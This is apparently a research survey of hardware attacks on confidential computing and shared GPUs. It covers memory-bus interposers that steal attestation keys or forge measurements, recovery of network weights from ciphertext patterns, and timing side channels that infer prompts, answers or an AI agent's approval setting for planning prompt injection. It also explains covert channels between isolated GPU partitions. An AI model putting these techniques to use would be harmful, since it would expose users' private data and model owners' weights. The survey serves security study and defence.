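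The attackers used their control of the operating system to place the victim's data on the one memory channel they could record. They also used it to empty the caches, so that the program had to fetch its data from memory, and to pause the enclave at chosen moments to line up the recording with the signing. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes and requires a compromised kernel.

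Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000, using old, second-hand logic analysers. The low price matters because operators of protected systems had argued that such attacks needed an expensive laboratory. The work still takes some skill because, according to SecurityWeek, the attacker has to solder the interposer to the memory module.

#### What the stolen key allows

Intel's attestation depends on a chain of keys. An enclave written by Intel protects each machine's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the attestation keys that sign reports about SGX enclaves and TDX virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues extracted a certification key from a machine that Intel rated fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation key and use it to sign any report they liked, on any computer.

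Some attacks of this kind would work even if Intel's enclave were better protected. Secret, a blockchain network, uses SGX to keep its transactions private, and all its validators share one master key. The researchers extracted a different key from Secret's own enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing to forge an attestation.

Researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, in a confidential VM on AMD's newest processors. The VM used "ciphertext hiding", a feature that stops the hypervisor from reading the VM's encrypted memory but does not stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext from the wires. OpenSSL's signing code runs in constant time, which prevents attacks that measure how long it takes but not dictionary attacks.

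### DDRop and the missing write

The earlier DDR5 equipment had to slow down the memory bus, which made it easier to detect. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact interposer that works at the memory's normal speed. Its parts cost $159 per system when the researchers built ten, excluding assembly and development. An attacker needs only one brief visit to install it and can do the rest in software.

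DDR5 sends commands differently from DDR4, which makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. DDRop instead exploits how memory handles errors. The interposer corrupts a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the module's error signal. The CPU continues as if the write had succeeded, but the old ciphertext is still in memory and decrypts normally when the CPU reads it back.

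De Meulemeester and colleagues used a missing write to take control of a page table on Intel TDX. A page table maps a virtual machine's addresses to physical memory. To protect these tables from the hypervisor, TDX encrypts them and lets only Intel's firmware, the TDX module, change them.

When a virtual machine needs another page for its table, the TDX module first fills the page with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the page keeps ciphertext that the attacker prepared earlier. That ciphertext decrypts into entries the attacker chose, which let the attacker's own virtual machine reach any physical address. The researchers report that this step works every time.

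They demonstrated two uses. In the first, they targeted another customer's virtual machine by changing the record that stores its settings. One setting is a debug flag, which lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory. The record is encrypted with a different key, so the attacker's changes decrypt to random bits. Each attempt has a 50% chance of turning the flag on, so three attempts would have an 87.5% chance. The attacker then copies the memory in readable form and restores the original record. The victim keeps running, and its attestation still looks normal.

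In the second, they forged an attestation. The TDX module records a measurement, a fingerprint of the software a virtual machine starts with. The attacker launches a machine containing a backdoor and replaces its measurement with that of a trusted program. When the machine requests an attestation report, Intel's genuine TDX module signs the false measurement, so the attacker doesn't need the stolen key that TEE.fail used to forge reports.

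Intel's integrity mode would stop the first attack but not the second. It detects changes made with another virtual machine's key, but in the second attack the attacker's machine changes its own record with the correct key. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD, but they demonstrated the forged measurements only on Intel TDX.

### What this means for AI services

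TEE.fail attacked the CPU and did not read anything from a GPU's memory. The CPU runs the confidential VM that controls the GPU and holds the keys for the encrypted link between them.

A customer of a confidential AI service normally checks two attestation reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU, before sending anything private. Chuang and colleagues forged the CPU report with the stolen key and used a genuine GPU report from another computer. The customer's check did not verify that both reports came from the same machine.

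They tested this on dstack, software from Phala Network for running applications inside TDX. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, passed the CPU and GPU checks while running with no protection. An operator could have read the prompts and answers. A company that releases its model's decryption key to any machine that passes the checks would also have given the operator its weights. The researchers did not report stealing a commercial model, but someone who stole one this way would get an exact copy without analysing the GPU's memory traffic.

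The researchers say the stolen keys let attackers "run AI workloads without any TEE protections" (The Hacker News, 2025). Protections inside the GPU do not help if the model never runs on a protected machine.

The gap appears to remain open as of December 2026. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors with a microcode update, a patch to the CPU's internal instructions. No published fix appears to stop operators from borrowing a GPU report in this way. Requiring both reports to name the same machine would not be enough, because someone with a stolen certification key can write anything in the CPU's report. Some blockchain service operators have begun checking where a server is located or accepting only particular CPUs. These measures make it harder for an attacker to take part but leave the encryption unchanged.

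DDRop may create a similar problem for AI services that use TDX. A virtual machine with a backdoor and a forged measurement could have a genuine GPU attached and receive the model's weights. De Meulemeester and colleagues did not test a GPU.

### Recovering a network from repeated ciphertexts

A plain dictionary is of little use for recovering a network's weights, but repeated ciphertexts can still reveal something about a network that runs on the CPU. In HyperTheft, Yuan and colleagues used these repetitions to build a substitute network that performs the same task.

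The attackers record whether two consecutive writes to an address produce the same ciphertext. A match counts as 1 and a change as 0, and these values from all the addresses form the trace. The matches come from intermediate results, since the program loads the weights before it runs. Two arbitrary results are rarely identical, but ReLU produces many zeros, and two in a row at the same address count as a match. Other functions map a wide range of numbers to a narrow one, where rounding can make different results identical. The pattern of matches therefore depends on the weights, though it contains too little information to work out each weight.

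Yuan and colleagues trained a second network, called a hypernetwork, to turn a trace into weights for a substitute for the victim's network. The attacker first trains small networks to distinguish pairs of image categories, such as cats and trucks, and records their traces. The hypernetwork generates weights from each trace, and training adjusts it according to how well the substitute distinguishes the same pair. After training on about 28 such tasks, the hypernetwork can produce weights for a new task from the trace of a single run of the victim's network. Training takes about seven and a half hours on one consumer graphics card.

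The attacker needs to know what kind of input the network takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it sorts inputs into categories or predicts a number. The attack does not require knowing the architecture, having the training data or being able to send requests to the network.

| Protected network | Task | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Chest X-rays, 2 categories | 90–95% | 86–89% |
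| LeNet | Handwritten digits, 2 categories | 94–98% | 87–89% |
| ResNet | Small photographs, 2 categories | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| ResNet | ImageNet photographs, 10 categories | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| ResNet, with 21 substitutes voting | ImageNet photographs, 10 categories | 90–95% | 91–94% |

Guessing between two categories gives 50%, so the substitutes for these tasks are clearly useful, but most are less accurate than the originals. The paper's headline range of 77% to 97% leaves out the weakest result in the table, 68% to 73% for ten categories. Voting among 21 sets of weights greatly improves this result. The attacker can generate all 21 from the same traces by adding random variation, so voting requires no further access to the victim.

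The substitutes also made other attacks easier. Yuan and colleagues trained a copy of a network on the network's outputs. When the copy started from HyperTheft's weights, it matched the original's accuracy after a number of requests equal to about 15% of the original's training examples, compared with at least 80% when it started from scratch. Using the substitutes, they also correctly guessed whether an image had been in the training data 57% to 66% of the time, where chance is 50%.

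#### How this would work on a real bus

None of these traces came from a memory bus. For most networks, Yuan and colleagues used Intel Pin, which records what a program does, because the tool they had planned to use on AMD's protected machines did not support the latest firmware. For large transformers, they used CipherLeak, which lets a hostile host collect ciphertexts at a coarser level. In those tests, they protected only the attention layers of an image model and treated the rest as public.

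They argue that an interposer could collect the same information. The hardware defences on Intel TDX stop software from reading ciphertext, but they do not stop someone from recording it on the bus. In one test, the attack still performed well when it missed 63 out of every 64 writes, so it might work for an attacker who can record only one of many memory channels. A cache creates a different kind of gap, because it can absorb several writes to the same address and send only the last to memory. The simulations do not show how well the attack would work on such a trace.

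*CIPHERSTEAL* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from weights to inputs, using memory write patterns to recover private data that users send to a protected network. Both attacks apply to networks that run on the CPU. In a confidential GPU server, the GPU keeps nearly all intermediate results in its own memory, so their ciphertexts do not appear on the host's memory bus. No one has used HyperTheft to reproduce a large language model.

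### Who is responsible for physical security?

Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope, both for TEE.fail and for related attacks. Intel did not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. AMD rules out a fix for an attack by De Meulemeester and other researchers in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Both companies point to technical papers that set out these limits before the attacks.

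The researchers reply that many people who use the technology assume it protects them from the machine's operator. Chuang and colleagues cite blockchain services that anyone can join with their own hardware if it passes attestation, so the person with the strongest reason to attack a machine may have it at home. BuilderNet, which uses TDX to assemble transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of other users undetected.

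De Meulemeester and colleagues make a similar argument about large cloud companies, since confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the provider. Besides technicians and governments, they point to anyone who could tamper with a memory module during delivery.

Intel's documents disclosed the limitation, but a customer cannot tell from an ordinary attestation report who has access to the server. Intel advises customers to learn about a platform's physical protection and suggests that owners identify the certificates of the machines they control. A customer can then refuse machines from unknown owners but still has to trust the known owner's staff and the security of its building. Someone who rents a GPU from a stranger through an open marketplace may have little reason to trust the operator's promise of physical security.

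## What can a tenant learn from a neighbour on the same GPU?

A tenant who rents part of a GPU can spy on a neighbour by timing their own program, because its speed depends partly on what the neighbour is doing. The tenant can do this even though they cannot attach a probe to the machine or read another customer's memory. If the neighbour's data pushes the spy's data out of a shared cache, the spy's next read of that data takes longer. If the scheduler gives the neighbour a turn on the processor, the spy waits until that turn ends. If both programs need the driver to move pages of memory, one request queues behind the other. A spy that repeats a small task thousands of times and records each delay gets a trace of the neighbour's activity. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) found that even tenants on separate GPUs can slow each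 other down through the host's memory.

To interpret the delays, attackers usually run a set of known programs beforehand, record each one's trace and train a classifier to match new traces to old ones. The classifier can only pick from the programs in its training set, so high accuracy on 20 models gives little idea of how it would handle a model that nobody has profiled. Several studies report an F1 score, which combines the share of each program's traces that the classifier identifies with the share of its guesses that are right. With 20 equally common programs, random guessing would score about 5%.

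### Three ways to share a GPU

By default, NVIDIA GPUs use time-slicing. The scheduler gives one program the whole GPU for a short period, then pauses it and gives the next program a turn. NVIDIA does not publish the length of a turn, but *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) measured a maximum of about 2 milliseconds on three consumer graphics cards of different generations.

A small program leaves most of the GPU idle during its turn. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) avoids this waste by letting several programs run at once, so they compete directly for caches and memory.

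Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Behind Bars* that each partition, or instance, has its own cores, cache slices, memory controllers and memory channels. An H100 supports up to seven instances, and a cloud provider can give each one to a different customer. NVIDIA presents the partitions as a security boundary and a way to keep performance predictable. Two programs inside one instance still take turns, as they would on a whole GPU.

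### Restricting the performance counters

Two earlier papers showed that sharing a GPU leaks information. In *Rendered Insecure* (2018), Naghibijouybari and colleagues identified the websites a neighbour was viewing and recovered part of the structure of a neural network. In *Leaky DNN* (2020), Wei and colleagues exploited the moments when a GPU switches between programs. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, delays at these switches revealed the architecture of the victim's neural network, including its layer dimensions.

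Both attacks used the GPU's performance counters, the same circuits that Hu and colleagues used to emulate bus snooping. A spy's own counts change when the victim disturbs the caches and memory they share, so the spy doesn't need to see the victim's counts.

NVIDIA's drivers now normally reserve the counters for privileged users, but *NVBleed* (2025) found that ordinary users could still read some counters for NVLink traffic. The restriction also does not stop programs from competing with each other. The main attacks published in 2026 get around the restriction by timing the spy's own work, using clocks that any GPU program can read.

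### Measuring the neighbour's turns

Kim and colleagues built their spy from an empty loop that takes 2.5 ms to run. This is slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU has to pause the loop once and give the neighbour a turn before finishing it. The total time is therefore:

total time = 2.5 ms + neighbour's turn + about 0.2 ms of overhead

A total of 3.2 ms means the neighbour ran for 0.5 ms. A longer loop would span several of the neighbour's turns and blur them together. The loop barely uses the caches or memory, so defences that protect a particular shared resource do not remove the signal.

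In the main test, the victim trained one of 20 published image classifiers on 4,000 photographs. Some of the classifiers were closely related, such as VGG-11 with and without batch normalisation. The spy's average F1 score across the three graphics cards was 94.8% when the victim used the photographs from the spy's training runs and 94.0% when it used different ones.

Other tenants made the task much harder. The score fell to 85.87% with a fixed number of extra programs running in the background, and to as low as 50.16% when the number varied. That is still about ten times better than guessing, but an attacker could not rely on any single result. The method recognises only designs on its list and cannot describe the layers of an unfamiliar one.

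MPS removes this particular signal between two neural networks because they no longer take turns using the GPU. A graphics program, such as a browser drawing a web page, still takes turns with them.

### Inferring an agent's approval setting

How long a neighbour's work takes can reveal much smaller differences than which model they are running. In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the same timing method to learn one instruction in the prompt of an AI agent, a language model that can use tools, for example to send messages or delete files. The instruction, set by the agent's operator, tells it either to ask the user before any consequential action or to act first. Someone planning to hide malicious instructions in a web page would want to know which agents act without asking.

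The attacker in this study knew the exact task and the wording of both possible instructions, and only had to work out which instruction was active. The victim was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The software had processed the instruction and stored it in the KV cache before the attacker began measuring, and the task that followed was the same in both cases. But the model uses the cached instruction as it processes each word of the task, so the instruction affects which experts it selects. The software ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work, and different selections took different amounts of time. In the first experiment, requests with the "ask first" instruction finished 83 ms sooner on average.

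The attacker first ran both versions of each task on the same GPU and recorded how long they took. The attacker then averaged the times of two of the victim's requests and picked the version whose recorded time was closer to that average. This was right in 46 of 48 cases on an A100. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues kept the correct answers hidden until they had fixed their predictions, and ran the spy and the victim inside one MIG instance. The spy was right in 47 of 48 cases, or 43 of 48 when the timing also included writing the answer.

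The largest experiment covered 120 scenarios involving operations such as deleting files, disclosing data and changing permissions. For actions the user had not approved, the spy identified the setting 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also right in 302 of 340 cases (89%) in which both instructions led the agent to the same decision, so the decision alone could not have revealed the setting.

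The spy slowed the victim severely:

| Spy's pause between measurements | Accuracy | Victim's median response time |
|---|---|---|
| No spy | – | 2.5 seconds |
| 5 ms | 62.5% | 3.8 seconds |
| 1 ms | 93.8% | 7.5 seconds |
| No pause | 95.8% | 11.8 seconds |

An operator would probably notice responses taking three times as long. Measuring less often reduced the slowdown, but with a 5 ms pause between measurements, the spy did little better than guessing.

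No third tenant used the GPU instance during the experiments, and the agent handled one request at a time. The spy also knew the order of the requests and which ones to average. In a batch, the expert choices for several users would contribute to the same running time. The study did not test whether the signal would still be detectable in that case, and it did not test instructions outside the known pair.

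The result may also depend on the serving software. Fu and colleagues examined vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, which combines the experts' work into a fixed series of kernels. It launched the same 216 kernels in all 360 steps they recorded. That regularity should weaken the signal, but they recorded these steps while the model was writing its answer, whereas the main attack takes its measurements while the model is reading the task. They did not try the attack on vLLM.

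### What sparse attention reveals about prompts and answers

In *SPARLEAK*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) inferred facts about what users had written, and reconstructed much of the model's answers, from which parts of the KV cache the GPU read. To save time on long texts, sparse attention uses only the cache entries for the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, such as the top 10%. This selection depends on the text, so the pattern of memory reads does too.

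Chen and colleagues' attack targets services that put the same public instructions before every user's question. The attacker monitors the memory pages that hold the cache entries for those instructions, not the question itself. When the researchers changed only the illness in a medical question, from obesity to asthma, the model attended to different parts of the instructions.

The spy uses a different measurement for each phase of inference. While the model reads the prompt, the spy fills selected lines of the GPU's shared cache and then checks how many of them the victim has displaced. More displaced lines mean more reads of the corresponding page. While the model writes its answer, the spy uses the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small store of recently used address translations. When the victim uses a page, it pushes out the translation for one of the spy's own pages, and the spy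 sees that its read of that page is slower. The models took 50 to 70 ms to produce each token, long enough for the spy to check all the monitored pages once.

One page holds the cache entries of several tokens, so the raw trace is coarse. Chen and colleagues used typical patterns of sparse attention to estimate which tokens within each page the model had selected. Depending on the model and the type of sparse attention, the spy identified the illness in 81% to 99% of questions with this step and 60% to 79% without it.

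They ran the attack on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU, with three language models of 7 to 8 billion weights (LongChat-7B, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-8B) and three types of sparse attention. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the nine combinations.

| Fact about the question | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | 60 | 81–99% |
| Age group | 8 | 62–100% |
| Gender | 2 | 91–100% |
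| Blood type | 8 | 55–100% |
| Entity in a financial question | 70 | 80–95% |
| Financial period | 4 | 92–99% |
| Financial topic | 5 | 86–95% |
| Area of law | 15 | 88–96% |
| Person's role in a legal question | 8 | 93–98% |
| Location in a legal question | 20 | 82–92% |

The average was 90.9%. The type of sparse attention often mattered more than the number of possible answers. On LLaMA3-8B, the spy identified the blood type in 55% of questions when the model chose entries by comparing its internal activations, and in nearly all when a small trained network chose the entries.

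In every row, the spy chose from a fixed list. The medical questions were also more uniform than real ones, because the researchers generated them by filling templates with values from a table. A real patient might mention two illnesses, or one that isn't on the list.

The spy also reconstructed an average of 87.3% of the tokens in the models' answers. Before the attack, Chen and colleagues collected a set of likely tokens from sample answers to the same type of task, and the classifier chose from that set rather than the model's whole vocabulary. It therefore could not recover an unusual name that never appeared in the samples. The short list of options may also explain some of its success, a possibility the researchers examine in a supplement.

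Preparation took about an hour for the questions and 13 to 20 hours for the answers. It normally requires a copy of the victim's model with the same settings. An attacker without one can instead send questions to the service while spying on it, and train on the resulting traces. This worked almost as well, with 91.0% of facts and 86.7% of tokens correct. The attack can therefore work on a model with secret weights, but only after the attacker has profiled that particular service from the same GPU.

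Unlike PolicySniff, the spy slowed its victim by less than 8%, which an operator could easily mistake for normal variation. The researchers used NVIDIA's Nsight Systems profiler, which did not require administrator rights on their machine, to find the point where reading ended and writing began. They say the attack does not depend on the profiler, because the cache and TLB traces show the same point.

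Chen and colleagues state that the attack keeps more than 90% of its effectiveness under realistic noise and after changes to the model, but the main paper gives no figures for these tests. The main results do not cover batches. If several users' questions in a batch followed the same instructions, the model would read the same pages for all of them, and the spy would see a mixture of their selections. The attack relies on a shared cache and TLB, so it needs a GPU without MIG partitions between the spy and the victim.

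### Counting a neighbour's kernels across MIG partitions

Gu and colleagues confirmed that a program in one MIG instance cannot push data out of another instance's cache, but they found a weaker effect that does cross between instances. Launching a kernel on the H100 triggers a memory barrier, a command that makes the GPU finish earlier memory operations before starting later ones. The barrier also briefly slows one type of read in the other instances by about 0.7%. A spy that times this read repeatedly can see when its neighbour launches kernels.

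Language models differ in how often they launch kernels. Using three-second recordings made with varied prompts, the spy identified the model from a list of 20 with an F1 score of 94.28%. It could also count the tokens in an answer, because the model launches kernels more often while generating text. For GPT-Neo 1.3B and answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the count was exact 97.4% of the time.

These results assume a fixed batch size, such as one request at a time. Prompt length was harder to infer, and very difficult for Llama-3.2 1B because the model processed the prompt so quickly.

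The side channel also worked on the H200, but it failed on two GPUs from the previous generation, the A100 and A30, where launching a kernel does not trigger a barrier. Gu and colleagues could not test MIG together with NVIDIA's confidential mode because NVIDIA had not yet released the necessary driver.

### Spying through page migration

In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) found two more ways to cross MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, a module that combines an Arm CPU and a Hopper GPU with a fast link between them. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, but its own memory is faster. The hardware therefore counts the GPU's reads from each region of CPU memory. After 256 reads from a region, it signals the driver to move the 64 KB page in use into GPU memory. The MIG partitions share both the counters and the driver.

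#### Two covert channels

The GH200 has 256 of these counters, in eight sets of 32. Suppose a receiver in one partition reads a page 254 times and then waits. To send a 1, a sender in another partition reads from enough regions in the same set to push out the receiver's counter. To send a 0, the sender does nothing. The receiver then reads the page two more times. If the page moves to GPU memory, the counter was still in place and the bit was 0. If the page doesn't move, the bit was 1.

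This covert channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5% errors when the sender and receiver used two sets at once. The two programs did not have the physical addresses that determine which set a page belongs to, so they requested 512 MB pages, each of which covers every set.

The other channel uses the driver's response time. On an idle machine, the receiver can make 20 to 30 extra reads before the driver moves its page. If the sender is also requesting pages, the driver takes longer. This channel carried 8,100 bits per second with 4% errors, but it delivered the message in only about half of the runs because the programs could not control how busy the driver was.

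#### Identifying an unwitting neighbour

The same delays reveal something about a neighbour who isn't cooperating, because starting a program, allocating memory and launching kernels all involve the driver.

| What the victim ran | Signal | Programs on the list | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's sample GPU programs | Driver delay | 25 | 93.6% |
| Language models | Driver delay | 20 | 93.7% |
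| CPU test programs that did not use the GPU | Driver delay | 25 | 89.0% |
| Small numerical GPU programs | Counters | 10 | 94.5% |

For the last result, the researchers had to change the victim programs to keep their data in CPU memory, because the counters only track a GPU program's reads from that memory.

Most of the language models were small, with about 3 billion weights or fewer. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also trained a classifier on recordings from CloudLab, a research cloud, and tested it on a GH200 at Lambda, a commercial provider, with a different driver version. It identified 72% of the recordings correctly, so some of the signal carries over to another provider's machine, but the test included only the 20 models used in training.

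A production service might be harder to identify. The spy recognised the language models largely from the activity as their programs started and loaded the weights. Chen and colleagues point out that services keep a model loaded between requests to avoid the delay of loading it again. A spy that arrived after the model had loaded could miss the most useful activity.

The same problem affects the estimate of text length. The spy estimated the total number of tokens in the prompt and answer from the timing of activity that occurs when the victim's program shuts down, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The test used one model, Gemma 3 1B, with 20 short prompts and one request at a time, and the totals ranged from 23 to 146 tokens.

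Gemma was also slow in this setup, taking about a third of a second per token, so an error of 4.6 tokens corresponds to roughly 1.5 seconds. If the timing error stayed the same on a service as fast as the one Chen and colleagues tested, the estimate would be off by more than 20 tokens. If the program handled several users in a batch or stayed running, the shutdown would no longer mark the end of one person's answer.

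Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported the leaks to NVIDIA, which didn't consider them a security issue. NVIDIA replied that the information was coarse and that customers who don't trust each other don't share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack doesn't need a shared NVLink connection. The reviewers who accepted the paper said that recovering the inputs or outputs of a language model would have made it stronger. They also found it unclear whether the attacks would work on other hardware designs.

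### Other routes between partitions and virtual machines

PolicySniff's timing spy detected nothing from a neighbouring MIG instance, but Fu and colleagues found a slow covert channel between instances. A cooperating sender, which any covert channel requires, ran in one instance of an A100 and alternated between heavy arithmetic and idling in half-second slots. A receiver in another instance, running as a different ordinary user, read the whole GPU board's power consumption from NVIDIA's monitoring software and recovered all 25,920 bits of the message in each of two tests.

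The GH200 attacks rely on customers sharing one copy of the GPU driver. On other machines, a provider can give each customer a virtual machine with its own driver, though NVIDIA does not support this on the GH200's Arm processors. But virtual machines can still share parts of the GPU itself. Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, used the GPU's address-translation buffers to spy on one virtual machine from another.

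## What leaks between tenants who share only the memory system or a link?

A cloud provider can give each tenant a whole GPU, so that tenants don't compete for its caches and processor time. But GPUs in the same server still use the same host memory. Their traffic passes through the same memory controller, the circuit that handles reads and writes for a group of memory modules. They may also share a PCIe switch or NVLink. In phones and many laptops, the CPU and GPU share a single memory and sometimes a cache. A spy program running on one processor can time its own accesses to these shared parts to learn what another processor is doing.

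### Two GPUs and one memory controller

In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (November 2026), Wei Song and colleagues ran a spy program and a victim program on separate GPUs with no NVLink between them. The spy program repeatedly timed reads of its own buffer in host memory, without administrator rights or performance counters.

A GPU can write to host memory directly, without the CPU handling each byte. A unit called the IOMMU checks these accesses and translates the GPU's addresses into physical ones. The translations are stored in page tables, which are also in host memory, and the IOMMU keeps recently used translations in a small cache. The delay arises in four steps:

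1. The victim's GPU writes to many different pages of host memory.
2. The IOMMU's cache cannot hold all the translations, so the IOMMU keeps looking them up in the page tables.
3. These lookups reach the memory controller along with the victim's data.
4. The spy's reads go through the same controller and have to wait longer.

The number of pages therefore matters more than the amount of data. With 4 KB pages, a victim that keeps rewriting the same 1 MB uses 256 pages, and the IOMMU may soon cache all their translations. If the victim spreads the same traffic over 256 MB, it uses 65,536 pages, and many translations will have left the cache before the GPU needs them again.

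The measurements fit this explanation. On a workstation with two RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, the researchers held the victim's traffic at 4 GB per second. Writing to a large region slowed the spy's reads by about 80 nanoseconds, but writing to a small region did not. The delay grew with the size of the region up to about 24 MB and then levelled off, so the spy could not distinguish between sizes above that.

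When the region was large, at 128 MB, each extra gigabyte per second of bandwidth still added about 3.8 nanoseconds to the spy's reads.

### Testing the explanation

Song and colleagues measured the delay at 70 to 79 nanoseconds with the IOMMU's address translation on. It disappeared when they turned translation off and returned to 70 nanoseconds when they turned it back on. Two attacks from 2023, DevIOus and IOTLB-SC, relied on a translation cache shared by the spy and victim. A shared cache cannot explain this result, because each GPU in the workstation had its own IOMMU and translation cache.

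The next experiment used a server with two processor sockets, each with its own memory controller. The spy's reads usually took 845 nanoseconds. They took 336 nanoseconds longer when the victim used the same controller as the spy, but differed by 0.3 nanoseconds when the victim used the other controller. Moving the spy to the other socket gave the same pattern.

There is strong evidence that the two GPUs interfere at the memory controller, but less direct evidence that page-table lookups cause the interference, because the researchers did not observe the lookups and switching off the IOMMU may change other parts of the data's route. They also could not repeat the IOMMU test on the other two machines because they did not administer them.

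Only writes from the GPU to host memory produced the effect. Transfers from host memory to the GPU changed the spy's read times by no more than 3 nanoseconds. This limits what the spy can learn about a language model, since most of the traffic between the model and host memory may go toward the GPU. In one test, the victim kept part of its model in host memory and fetched weights at about 8 GB per second, but it sent back only about 1 GB per second. The spy's reads slowed by 6 nanoseconds.

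The channel worked between processes, containers and user accounts. A program on the CPU could also trigger it, slowing the spy by up to 210 nanoseconds once the program's data exceeded the CPU's 82.5 MB cache.

### Sending messages and inferring the length of answers

In the covert-channel test, a cooperating sender wrote to many pages to send a 1 and paused to send a 0. At 20 bits per second, the receiver recovered 512 random bits without an error. Repeat tests at that speed had error rates of 1% to 2%, and the rate rose to about 9% at 100 bits per second. A 256-bit encryption key takes 13 seconds to send at 20 bits per second.

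In the side-channel attack, the victim was a language model that kept some of its weights in host memory. The spy's reads were slower while the model was writing an answer, so the length of the slow period indicated the length of the answer. The researchers trained the spy on one run of the victim's software and tested it on a fresh run.

A rank correlation measured how well the spy ordered the answers by length, with 1 meaning exactly the right order. For refusals, the measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the spy's accuracy on refused requests and on answered ones. Guessing would give 0.5.

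| Model | Correlation with answer length | Balanced accuracy for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, three sizes | 0.95–0.998 | 0.955 for the smallest; 0.65 and 0.82 in two runs of the largest |
| Mistral-7B | 0.997 | No signal |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.959 | No better than guessing in the one usable run |

The spy identified refusals only by their length. Mistral-7B refused only 2 of the 22 prompts it should have refused and answered the others at full length, so the spy had almost nothing to detect. The best result, 0.955, came from a test of 44 prompts on a model with half a billion weights.

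### Why the attack often failed

The correlations in the table cover only recordings in which the spy could tell where each answer started and ended. For the three larger models in the main test, it could do so in six of nine fresh runs. In the other three runs, it merged separate answers or split one answer into many. The spy's read times also drifted. On the workstation, they shifted by 250 to 400 nanoseconds within a minute, far more than a real language model changed them.

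The researchers also chose the answer lengths for the main test. When the model decided for itself when to stop, the correlation fell to between 0.71 and 0.80. If the spy only had to sort answers into short, medium and long, a coarse measure of how busy the victim was worked just as well for most models.

The attack worked only when requests arrived one at a time, at least a couple of seconds apart. With gaps of a second or less, the spy could not separate one answer from the next. When the victim handled two requests at once, the spy detected only two separate periods of activity across 60 requests. A busy commercial service would rarely leave long enough gaps between requests.

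The attack also needed other traffic to keep the host memory busy. The spy could generate this traffic itself, but an operator might notice. Timing the reads did not slow the victim, which produced 3.06 tokens per second with or without the spy.

Spying failed most clearly against production software. Song and colleagues tested vLLM with LMCache, which moves part of the KV cache to host memory. The spy scored between 0.495 and 0.497 across four configurations, including one with 48 simultaneous requests. A score of 0.5 means that it could not tell an active model from an idle one, and 1 means that it always could.

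One possible reason is that LMCache writes to host memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with little traffic in between. In a synthetic test, continuous traffic at 50 GB per second scored 0.85, and bursts with the same peak speed scored 0.54. But the bursts carried much less data overall. When the researchers made the average speeds equal, continuous traffic scored 0.57 and bursts scored 0.54, so low average traffic may explain the failure equally well.

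They estimated that a model on that machine had to write an average of about 2 GB per second for the spy to detect it. The threshold must vary between machines, because on the workstation the spy detected a model that wrote less than 1 GB per second. The production test also ran on a different server from the most successful attacks, so the hardware may have contributed to the failure.

Serving software does not always prevent the leak. The attack worked well on SGLang, another serving program, when SGLang kept weights in host memory and sent data back from the GPU at a steady 6 GB per second. Tenants are most exposed when their model is too big for the GPU and they send it one request at a time. A model that fits in GPU memory writes very little to the host besides its answers.

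### Separating controllers and flattening the footprint

An operator can stop the interference by placing tenants who don't trust each other on different memory controllers. In the two-socket test, this reduced the delay from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. Both the GPU's connection and the tenant's host memory have to be on the intended socket. That server had six GPUs but only two sockets, so this arrangement could separate its tenants into only two groups.

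Footprint flattening is a defence that lets tenants keep sharing a memory controller. The victim writes to extra pages so that a task with a small memory footprint looks the same as one with a large one. Song and colleagues let the spy retrain against the defence. The spy's balanced accuracy still fell from 0.96 to 0.70 when the victim padded its footprint to 64 MB, and to 0.47 at 256 MB, which is no better than guessing.

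In the test, the spy only had to distinguish a small footprint from a large one. The attacks on answer length and refusals depend on when the traffic stops, so a service would probably have to keep padding between answers to block them. The extra writes use memory bandwidth, and the researchers did not measure how much this would slow a real service. They also suggested using larger memory pages, which would reduce the number of translations, but did not test this.

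### Phones and other devices with one memory

A server's GPU has its own memory and uses the host's for only some of its data. In a phone or a small embedded computer, the GPU may use the same memory chips as the CPU for everything, so a program on the CPU competes with all the traffic that misses the GPU's caches.

Banerjee and colleagues suggested using this competition to spy on an accelerator but did not test the idea. Cieslewicz (2022) built such a spy in *Extracting Neural Network Models via Contention-Based Side Channel Attacks* and tested it on an NVIDIA Xavier AGX, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The spy ran on the CPU and the victim's neural network on the GPU.

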